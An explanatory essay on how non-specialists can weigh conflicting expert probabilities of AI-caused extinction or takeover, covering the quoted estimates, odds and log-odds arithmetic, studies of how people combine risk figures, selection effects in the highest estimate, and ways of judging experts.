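# How to weigh conflicting expert estimates of AI catastrophe when you cannot judge the arguments

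## The estimates and what they measure

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a specified disaster, such as human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Researchers often call this number p(doom). Published estimates range from zero to 99.99%, and the people who gave them include Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners, safety researchers at the leading AI companies, and chief executives.

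Most people who read these figures cannot judge the technical arguments for them. They can still trust the most alarmed expert or the best-qualified one, take an average or a middle value, or give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts came true. Depending on the rule, the same handful of estimates can produce an answer above 90% or below 1%. But these rules all depend on the experts having estimated the same thing, and mostly they have not.

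### The public argument in late 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. His concern, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task and that might arise once AI systems start improving themselves. He thinks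 present chatbots carry a low extinction risk.

The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% within a decade seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had made a stronger claim a year earlier. It became a New York Times bestseller in 2025. Bateman and Soares (2025) debated its thesis on a podcast in *Will AI Kill Us All?* Soares means the book's title literally. He told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried, that he has in mind "the last human drawing the last breath".

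Other people with long careers in the field find these fears absurd. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to head AI research at Meta, called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* lists the optimists' reasons: developers test and monitor their systems, people tend to fix problems before they become disasters (the Y2K bug is the usual example), and even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control physical things.

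Some estimates are close to certainty. Soares told The Times in August 2025 that extinction was "at least 95%" likely if current trends continue. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* and TASS's *Ex-Google, Microsoft engineer says risk of humanity's demise due to AI* both relayed the remark. In October 2026 he gave Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, a lower figure for a shorter period, "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* quoted it, and IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* rightly labelled it a personal assessment. Yudkowsky told a reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him, according to the reporter's account in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. The highest figure in general circulation is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist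 Roman Yampolskiy, which Scribner (2026) includes in a round-up, *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time span and condition | Where and when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | at least 95% | human extinction | no date; if current trends continue | The Times, August 2025 | TASS |
| Nate Soares | more than 50% | human extinction | within a decade | interview with Nicholas Thompson, October 2026 | IBTimes UK |
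| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | his post on X, September 2026 | IBTimes Australia |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | within a decade | BBC Newsnight, 9 September 2026 | NDTV Profit |
| Jensen Huang | 0% | AI destroys the world | by 2030 | public remarks, 2026 | NDTV Profit |
| Yann LeCun | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", undefined | none | his post on X, 2026 | Scribner |

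LeCun's row contains no probability, because he only compares one unquantified risk with another. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gives no probability either. She told Fortune (2026) "It's not zero" and said that anything beyond that would be guessing. A rule that uses stated probabilities leaves both of them out, so even a perfect average of the published numbers would miss part of expert opinion. It is hard to say whether including the missing opinions would lower the average. LeCun's presumably would, but Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement that ranks extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a priority, so she is not an obvious sceptic.

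### Hinton on his own figure

Hinton's estimate is probably the most widely repeated, and he has been franker about its uncertainty than most of the people who repeat it. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he said on Newsnight, "Nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate," but added that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Scribner quotes him telling CNN a month earlier that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

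Hinton has also used much the same figure for different events. In an earlier television interview reported by Fortune, he gave 10% to 20% for AI systems taking control away from people, with no mention of deaths. Digital Watch's session report *Are we creating alien beings?* records 20% for catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In October 2026 he gave the Guardian 10% to 20% for extinction over the coming decades, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He has also shortened his timeline for the danger, from 30–50 years to 10–20 and now to ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's report on the Newsnight interview, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

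These figures cannot all be careful measurements. If the chance of a takeover and the chance of extinction are both 10% to 20%, then nearly every takeover must end with everybody dead, which Hinton does not claim. If the risk is about the same over one decade as over several, then nearly all of it must fall in the first. More likely, he has one rough sense of serious danger and uses a familiar number to convey it. According to 凤凰网, he told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and wanted to get across that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

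In an interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton described LeCun and Yudkowsky as the two extremes and said the truth probably lies between them, though he did not know where. His estimate of 10% to 20% is therefore already, to some extent, a compromise between theirs, and someone who averages all three may be counting LeCun and Yudkowsky twice.

Huang objected to the figure on the grounds that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the point more carefully to CNN. She said that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, and that the extinction forecasts lack the detail needed for that. The critics are right about this, since nobody has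 a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. But the objection applies equally to Huang's estimate of 0%, and it doesn't show that the true risk is low.

These estimates are subjective probabilities, meaning they measure how strongly a person believes something. They are imprecise, so the difference between Hubinger's "more than 10%" and someone else's 15% may mean nothing. But loose phrasing can't explain a gap as large as the one between 95% and 0.4%.

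### Probability, odds and log odds

The rules for combining estimates use three ways of writing the same belief. A probability, p, runs from 0 to 1. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and ln 0.25 is about −1.39. Raising e to the power of the log odds gives the odds again, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.25/1.25 = 20%. An even chance has odds of 1 and log odds of 0.

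Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them. Suppose we see evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of catastrophe double, whatever they were before. Someone at 10% (1 to 9) moves to 2 to 9, about 18%, and someone at 95% (19 to 1) moves to 38 to 1, about 97%. On a log-odds scale, both have moved by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Distances between experts look very different in probabilities and in log odds. Soares's 95% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% are five percentage points apart, so a newspaper reader could sensibly treat them as similar. In odds they are 19 to 1 and 9,999 to 1, and the gap in log odds is about 6.3, almost as wide as the gap between 95% and 3%. Similarly, 0.4% and 3% look alike as probabilities but are two units of log odds apart. A flat 0% has no place on the log scale (its logarithm is minus infinity), and no evidence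 could move someone who really held it, because updating multiplies the prior odds and zero times anything is zero. Huang presumably means that the risk is too small to worry about.

### Different outcomes, time spans and conditions

IBTimes Australia described the figures from Hinton, Hubinger, Yudkowsky and others as different numbers on the same claim. That is fair if the claim is only that the present course is unsafe, but it doesn't justify doing arithmetic with the figures, such as averaging them.

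The estimates differ first in the outcome they measure. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophical paper, defines P(doom) as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Large surveys of researchers have used "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader because it includes futures in which people live on without any say in what happens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which doesn't specify an outcome. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, is more exact about the outcome but gives no number. If people build superintelligence without more robust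 alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". He treats those deaths as possible rather than expected, and "most people" falls short of extinction.

The choice of outcome can affect an estimate more than any other disagreement. A chart of expert estimates in Scribner's article, from MIT and University of Queensland researchers, gives a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. An expert could consistently accept that figure and still put the chance of extinction by 2100 under 1%. Similarly, someone who gives an AI takeover a 20% chance and thinks a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone has an extinction estimate of 5%. The press could report either number as that person's p(doom).

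Different time spans also make the estimates hard to compare. Huang's 0% covers the period to 2030, Hubinger's 10% runs to about 2036, and many surveys ask about 2100. Comparing Hubinger's figure with a survey answer requires extending it over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, or 7.4 decades. The simplest way is to assume that each decade carries the same 10% risk if humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving one decade is then 0.9, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.46, and the risk by 2100 is about 54%. The same method converts a 25% risk by 2100 into a little under 4% per decade.

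A constant rate is a strong assumption, and perhaps a bad one for AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) separates risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from risks that belong to a single event, such as the invention of a new technology. Much of the worry about superintelligence is about the second kind. If the danger lies mainly in the first few years after somebody builds it, people who survive those years may face much less risk afterwards. If the 10% risk halves each decade, for example, the total by 2100 is about 19% instead of 54%. But if the dangerous systems arrive later than Hubinger expects, most of the risk lies beyond his ten years, and the total could exceed 54%. We can't tell which is right from his estimate for one decade, which was also "more than 10%" rather than exactly 10%.

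Conditions are the easiest thing to lose. The book's title begins with "If". MIRI words its own position the same way: if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". To turn such a conditional estimate into a plain forecast, one multiplies it by the chance that the condition holds, then adds whatever risk remains if it does not:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe if not built)

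Two people can agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and still give very different estimates of catastrophe, because they disagree about whether anyone will build it. For example, both might put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if superintelligence is built. Ignoring the risk from weaker AI, a person who thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds it in the period arrives at an overall estimate of 57%. A person who expects governments to stop the work, and so puts that chance at 20%, arrives at 19%.

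On this reading, Soares's two figures are consistent, though they look like a change of mind. A 95% risk from superintelligence, multiplied by a 53% chance that it arrives within the decade, gives about 50%. Soares did not present this calculation, and he gave the figures more than a year apart, so it shows only that they are compatible. The 95% was his estimate of the risk if AI development stays on its current path. He wants governments to leave that path by halting the training of general-purpose AI, so a reader who ignores the condition will be more pessimistic than he is.

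### The five-estimate example

The rules for combining numbers are easiest to compare on a small fixed set. The five-estimate example uses 95%, 25%, 10%, 3% and 0.4%. The 95% represents an individual who is nearly certain of catastrophe, and the closest match is Soares's remark to The Times. The other four are medians, the middle answers of groups. The median was 25% among AI safety leaders surveyed in early 2026 and 10% among AI researchers in a much larger survey. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, it was 3% among domain experts and 0.4% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years.

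| Estimate | Odds | Log odds | Whose | Outcome and time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | a near-certain individual | extinction, no date, if current trends continue |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 | AI safety leaders (median) | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | AI researchers (median) | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date |
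| 3% | 1 to 32 | −3.48 | domain experts (median) | extinction by 2100 |
| 0.4% | 1 to 249 | −5.52 | superforecasters (median) | extinction by 2100 |

The set gives one man's estimate the same standing as the middle estimate of a large group. It also has the comparison problems described above, since the 25% and the 10% include disempowerment, the 3% and the 0.4% do not, and the 95% depends on a condition that the others lack. Part of the spread would disappear if all five had estimated the same event, though nobody knows how much. A different choice of five could also have given different answers. The example shows how the rules behave, and nothing computed from it is an estimate of the actual risk.

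## Trusting only the highest estimate

In the five-estimate example, the rule "believe the most alarming expert" gives 95%, and would do so even if the other four estimates were all 0.4%. Few people would defend the rule in those words, but someone who reads a week of headlines and believes only Soares's figure has followed it.

### How people combine conflicting risk estimates

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, surveyed 646 adults at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each person imagined moving to one of two areas that differed only in the risk of an illness caused by pollution. Two scientific studies disagreed about the risk in Area A. The risk in Area B was known exactly, and a computer program changed it until the person found the two areas equally attractive. Someone who gave the two studies equal weight would settle on a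 risk midway between their estimates.

In one version, the studies put the risk of nerve disease at 110 and 240 cases per million. Equal weighting would give 175, but the average answer was 191, which corresponds to a weight of about 62% on the higher study. Thirteen of the 58 respondents answered 240, which gives the lower study no weight.

These respondents had all seen the lower figure first. Viscusi and colleagues showed other people the same two figures in the opposite order, and told some groups that the second study was also more recent.

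| Figures in the order shown | Second study described as newer | Respondents | Mean answer | Implied weight on the higher study | Chose 240 | Chose 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 240 | no | 58 | 191 | 62% | 13 | 0 |
| 240, 110 | no | 29 | 170 | 46% | 1 | 4 |
| 110, 240 | yes | 94 | 197 | 67% | 23 | 0 |
| 240, 110 | yes | 74 | 159 | 38% | 0 | 18 |

The order in which people hear two estimates matters more than which one is more alarming. Averaged over the two orders, respondents gave the higher study a weight of only about 54% without dates and 53% with them. When the lower figure came last and was newer, almost a quarter of the respondents adopted it outright, and nobody adopted the higher one. So many people do discard one of two conflicting estimates, but they often keep the one they heard last. Someone who first took an interest in AI risk after Coxon's resignation may hold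 their belief partly because of timing.

People showed some sign of fearing the worst case specifically. In another part of the survey, about lymph cancer, Viscusi and colleagues told everyone that the studies averaged 130 cases per million. They told some people that the studies ranged from 125 to 155, and others that they ranged from 105 to 135. The first group gave significantly higher answers, although the average and the width of the range were the same.

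In a later experiment, *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (1999), Viscusi, Magat and Huber found a clearer tilt toward the higher estimate. They asked about cancer from air pollution and varied who supplied the figures. Some came from government scientists and others from scientists at the polluting company, which has an obvious interest in a low number. Respondents gave disproportionate weight to the higher estimate whoever it came from, particularly when the experts disagreed, even though it would have been reasonable to trust the company less. Smokers favoured the higher estimate less than non-smokers did.

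Both experiments measured people's choices, which may not reflect their beliefs. Someone might think that 175 is the best guess for Area A and still prefer a known risk of 185 to a disputed one because they dislike uncertainty. Viscusi and his co-authors treat the chosen figure as the person's own risk assessment, which is correct if people care only about the probability of getting cancer. If people also dislike uncertainty, the figure overstates how high they thought the risk was.

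In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, Cameron (2002) asked 608 university students to guess the average local temperature for 2011–2020, showed them forecasts attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, and let them revise their guesses. Most of the revised guesses looked like weighted averages of the student's first guess and the two forecasts. Cameron found no evidence on average of "alarmist learning", which she defined as giving outside information a total weight above 100%. Her result doesn't contradict the pollution experiments, because they tested which of two outside sources gets more weight.

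She also found, perhaps more importantly here, that the further apart the two forecasts were, the more the students stuck to their own first guess. If people treat AI forecasts the same way, someone who already puts the risk at 95% and learns that experts disagree widely will tend to stay at 95%, even though the disagreement is a reason to doubt any single figure.

*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports a similar asymmetry. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though both groups received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments. A reader who has adopted Soares's 95% as their own view could therefore give the other four estimates less weight than a reader who treats it as one of five outside opinions.

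None of these experiments closely resembles the AI case. The pollution studies disagreed by a factor of about two, over risks of one or two in ten thousand, while the AI estimates of 0.4% and 95% differ by a factor of more than 200. Most respondents in 1991 answered near the middle. The experiments suggest that a substantial minority will adopt one extreme figure, somewhat favoring the more alarming one, but they don't show that the public as a whole believes the highest estimate.

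### Choosing one expert instead of averaging

Picking the highest estimate is one version of a more common habit, looking for the right person to believe. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds (2012)* concludes from earlier research that people are reluctant to use averages and prefer to rely on experts. Yet in four studies reported in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones.

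People who hear someone else's estimate usually either choose between it and their own or average the two. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared these strategies and found, to their surprise, that averaging was more effective. In their model, which strategy works better depends on how much the two judges differ in accuracy, how likely a person is to spot the better one, and how far the judges rely on the same information.

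Choosing one expert is hard to do well because averaging can be more accurate than even the better expert. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Suppose two experts have no bias and their random errors are independent. The typical size (standard deviation) of the error is a for the better expert and b for the other. The average of their estimates has an error variance of (a² + b²)/4, while the better expert's estimate has a variance of a². The average is therefore more accurate when b² is less than 3a², or b is less than about 1.73 times a.

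Averaging two experts' estimates is more accurate than always picking the better expert, unless the other expert's errors are typically at least 73% larger. In practice, people will also sometimes pick the wrong expert. Averaging helps less if both experts have read the same papers and make the same mistakes, because shared errors don't cancel.

A reader could try to give better experts more weight, but this is difficult with many experts. *The Effectiveness of Imperfect Weighting in Advice Taking* attributes the strength of plain averages partly to people's errors in estimating who is more accurate, which build up as the number of judges grows. With only two judges the problem may be smaller. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* offers a compromise, a "small-crowd" strategy that relies on a small part of the panel. This strategy did at least as well as averaging everybody under a wide range of conditions.

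These results allow for trusting a single expert when there is good reason to think that expert is much more accurate than the rest. The rule of believing the highest estimate requires no such reason, since it selects experts by the answer they gave.

### How the highest estimate rises with the number of experts

Selecting experts by their answers creates a statistical problem that gets worse as more of them give estimates. Suppose many equally competent experts estimate the same risk, and their log odds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of them would give figures between 2.4% and 33%, which is mild disagreement by the standards of this debate.

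If you ask ten of them and keep the highest answer, you are keeping the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution, which on average lies 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. The centre has log odds of −2.20 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the highest answer has log odds of about −2.20 + 1.54 × 1.5 = 0.11. That gives odds of about 1.12 to 1, or a probability of 53%. With 100 experts, the highest answer is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the centre, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

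| Experts asked | Expected highest estimate | Expected lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 83% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.09% |

(The percentages are the expected log odds, converted back.)

Someone who trusts only the highest estimate would go from 10% to 93% as the number of experts grew, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. Trusting only the lowest would take them below one in a thousand for the same reason. With 1,000 answers, either approach ignores almost all of the experts.

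The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.5, the highest estimates are 34%, 58% and 74%. Real estimates also cluster at round numbers, and extreme ones may be more common than a bell curve implies. A bias shared by all the experts would move the whole group up or down, so its centre might not be the true risk. But the highest estimate would still rise with the size of the group. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

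If the experts' estimates differ only because of random error, using the highest estimate is less accurate than using one picked at random. With ten experts, the average squared error (in log odds) is about 2.7 times as large.

Under the same model, a 95% estimate lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the centre, so only about three experts in 10,000 would give a figure that high. The chance that at least one person does is 0.3% in a group of ten, 26% in a group of 1,000 and 95% in a group of 10,000. A competent person's estimate of 95% is therefore weak evidence if newspapers found it by searching a whole profession for striking quotations. It would be much stronger evidence if we had chosen that person before knowing their answer.

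Published estimates are not random draws, and the highest ones are not necessarily high by chance. Soares and Yudkowsky give extreme estimates because they accept an argument that most others don't. The calculation can't show whether that argument is sound, but it does show that an estimate deserves no extra trust just for being the highest, since some estimate would be the highest whatever the truth was.

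Anyone who trusts only the highest estimate also cannot stop at 95%, because Yampolskiy's is 99.99%. They would have to adopt that figure on his word alone, and no further expert, however well informed, could bring it down. Trusting only the lowest estimate would mean adopting Huang's 0%. Most people who trust an extreme figure presumably chose it because they find the person who gave it believable, and they then need a reason for believing that person.

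### Precaution and belief

Some people lean towards the pessimist because it seems safer to believe the higher number. If we overestimate the danger, we waste money and delay some useful technology, but if we underestimate it, everyone could die.

That is a good argument for caution, but people can be cautious without changing what they believe. A homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting the house to burn down. The same applies to Hinton's remark about the car, since most people would refuse to get in even if the chance of rolling over were 1%.

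A simple rule for such decisions compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it should prevent. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss if it happens, f the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, and C its cost. The precaution is worth taking if

p × f × L > C, or equivalently p > C/(f × L).

A measure that would halve the risk and cost a thousandth of what is at stake is worth taking if the risk is above 0.001/0.5 = 0.2%. Every figure in the five-estimate example is above that, including 0.4%, so the pessimist and the superforecasters can both vote for it. The threshold already accounts for the size of L, so raising p to 95% because the stakes are high would count them twice.

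Using the highest estimate as a safety margin can do harm when a measure requires a large sacrifice. If halving the risk means giving up a fifth of everything at stake, the measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.2/0.5 = 40%. Of the five estimates, only the 95% is that high. A person who believes the risk is 3% but adopts 95% to be safe would accept a sacrifice that their own beliefs don't justify.

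As a safety margin, engineers may build a dam for a bigger flood than they expect, because a dam that is slightly too low does far more damage than one that is slightly too high. But they don't forecast the bigger flood. Uncertainty about a probability is not by itself a reason to raise the estimate. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should put the overall risk at 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10% and use that figure in the calculation.

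Some theorists instead defend a rule called maxmin expected utility, under which you list the probabilities you can't rule out and choose the action that does best under the least favourable of them. It is a serious proposal for cases where nobody knows the odds, and the respondents who treated a disputed risk as being as high as the worst estimate may have been doing something like it. But it is a rule for acting, and a person can follow it without believing that the worst probability is the true one. It also requires a way to decide which probabilities to list. If every published estimate qualifies, one outlier determines the decision, and adding experts can only make the list more extreme.

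Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, are less favourable to this kind of caution. They count aversion to ambiguity among the distortions that imprecise risk estimates produce, and they warn that people tend to overreact when a severe outcome has an uncertain probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe errors in both directions. People judge risks partly by how easily examples come to mind, so a vivid event can lead to excessive precautions, and the lack of one can lead to inaction. It is hard to say which error is more likely for AI, because people have no example of an extinction caused by AI to recall, but there have been many vivid warnings.

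Precautions can also do harm. Halting AI development might delay a medical treatment or leave the technology to a less careful government. Someone who accepts only the most alarming estimate for AI should, to be consistent, do the same for the halt, but the rule then supports both halting and continuing. Comparing the two options requires probabilities that are as accurate as possible for both.

### Whether the most pessimistic expert has looked hardest

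The better defence of the rule is that the pessimists may know more. Most AI researchers work on making systems perform better, and they may have thought only briefly about extinction before answering a survey. Yudkowsky and Soares study the danger professionally. If most people who have studied a bridge closely refuse to cross it, a passer-by has a reason to worry that doesn't depend on the arithmetic of extremes.

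But people who study AI risk closely don't agree on anything like 95%. The AI safety leaders in the five-estimate example also work on the danger, and their median was 25%. Going from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1) takes evidence that is 57 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Soares might have such evidence, or an equally strong argument, but long hours of study don't establish that he does.

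People who study AI risk can also be more alarmed about it without their study having caused the alarm. Those who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend a career on it, so specialists could have been more worried than other researchers from the day they started. The same is true of optimists who have built AI systems for decades. Their experience might be informative about the risk, or they might have entered and stayed in the field because they never thought it dangerous.

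Readers can test which rule they are following by imagining that Soares, the pessimist, found a mistake and lowered his estimate to 5%. A reader who trusts him because he has studied the problem most carefully should then lower their own estimate. A reader who would instead look for someone else at 95% was relying on the number being high. Only the first reader has a defensible reason to trust Soares, and it depends on what he has studied, how his judgments have held up, and whether raising the alarm early should earn him extra weight.

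## What a non-specialist can check about the experts

Someone who can't follow the technical arguments can still learn a good deal about the people who make them. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes the novice/two-expert problem, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide whom to believe without relying on any opinion of their own about the subject. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can ask whether a witness was really at the scene and has good eyesight.

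Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: how the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. He thinks past accuracy may be the most useful, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so it has to be treated separately. The other four are easier to look up for AI, though a reader must first decide whose opinions to look up.

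### Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe

Machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers and forecasters all have some claim to be the experts, and their medians in the five-estimate example range from 0.4% to 25%.

Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". Experts in the strong sense hold unusually many true beliefs about the main questions in their field and can work out the answers to new ones. Experts in the weak sense know the evidence, the arguments and what other specialists think, but could still be wrong about the main questions. Safety researchers are experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense, but nobody can yet show that they, or anyone else, are experts in the strong sense.

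Years of study don't guarantee expertise. Grundmann, in *Experts*, defines experts as people who have more evidence and better reasoning skills than most and are also competent by an absolute standard. He gives the example of Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who was never an expert on personality because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull. Khlaaf's complaint that extinction forecasts can't be proved or disproved is a milder version of the same worry.

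An extinction estimate also covers several fields, because it depends on how AI systems will behave, whether they could build weapons or factories, and whether governments would step in. A machine-learning researcher has special knowledge of how AI systems behave but may know no more than a newspaper reader about what governments would do. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses "epistemic trespassing", in which experts judge questions outside their own field, where they are usually less reliable. Nearly everyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe does this on some part of the question, which is a reason to consult more than one kind of expert.

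### Arguments and credentials

Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman suggests they can watch how experts respond to each other in a debate. If Soares answered every objection and his opponent left most of Soares's points unanswered, a listener would have some reason to think Soares knew more. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority and says it is not conclusive evidence.

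Performance in a debate may be very weak evidence of expertise. Grundmann points out that a quack can debate as well as a real expert, or better, and Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outperform experts who lack their skill. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent years answering objections to their view, while most machine-learning researchers have rarely had to defend theirs in public. The pessimists are therefore likely to sound better prepared even if they are wrong.

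A reader can check some statements in the debate without knowing anything about neural networks. For example, Hinton has given the same estimate, 10% to 20%, for an AI takeover and for extinction, and Huang's 0% covers only the years to 2030. These checks show who is careful with numbers, but they reveal little about how dangerous AI is.

Credentials don't settle the disagreement, because both sides have excellent ones. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group. Their credentials set them apart from Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, but making neural networks work is a different skill from predicting what the technology will do to humanity.

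Eminent scientists also go wrong late in their careers. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Levy says long-running disputes tend to have people with excellent credentials on both sides.

### Financial, reputational and ideological interests

Goldman cites a 1999 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association to show how much interests can matter. Among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But the gap is large enough to justify asking who pays an expert.

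The people who give AI catastrophe estimates have interests that could push their estimates up or down. The table lists pressures that come with their positions, but it is not evidence that those pressures changed any particular person's estimate.

| Who | Pressure towards a low estimate | Pressure towards a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives (Huang, Amodei) | sales, investment, lighter regulation | a name for responsibility; a dangerous product also sounds like a powerful one |
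| Safety staff at AI companies (Hubinger) | salary, shares, discomfort at helping to build something deadly | the importance of their own work |
| Safety nonprofits (Soares, Yudkowsky) | the wish to be taken seriously by officials | donations, book sales, years of public commitment |
| Senior AI scientists (LeCun, Hinton) | pride in the field, research funding, having dismissed the danger before | attention, a place in history for having given the warning |
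| Forecasters | nobody can collect credit for having predicted extinction | publicity for a striking forecast |

Ideology matters as well as money. Someone who thinks new technology nearly always makes people better off, or who distrusts regulation, will find a low estimate easier to accept. A campaigner who regards talk of extinction as a distraction from the harm AI companies do today may too. Many safety researchers, by contrast, chose their careers because they believe preventing human extinction is among the most important things a person can do, and a high estimate confirms that they chose well.

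It is often unclear which way an expert's interests would bias an estimate. Amodei's 25% estimate looks like an admission against interest, since he runs a company that builds AI. But Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and people may want a careful developer more if they think AI is dangerous. Levy makes a similar point about climate science, where each side accuses the other of being motivated by money. He doesn't think the accusations are equally true, but he doubts that a novice can tell which side is right.

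An expert's interest in a conclusion is a reason to give their estimate less weight, but it doesn't make the opposite estimate more likely to be right. Nvidia would want Huang to be reassuring whether AI was safe or deadly, so his reassurance is weak evidence of either. Soares's estimate has the same problem to some extent. He co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he was always likely to give a high figure in his next interview, and hearing it again adds almost nothing to what readers of the book already know.

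### Why an uncritical follower adds no evidence

Goldman uses similar reasoning to explain why counting the experts on each side can mislead. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand such followers would not make the guru's opinion more likely to be true.

He proves this with conditional probabilities. Let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Let X be the event that one expert warns of it, and Y the event that another expert does. By Bayes' rule, one expert's warning multiplies the odds of H by

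P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and the two warnings together multiply them by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in the last bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's warning adds no evidence to X's. The same is true if Y repeats 80% of X's true warnings and 80% of the false ones, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1.

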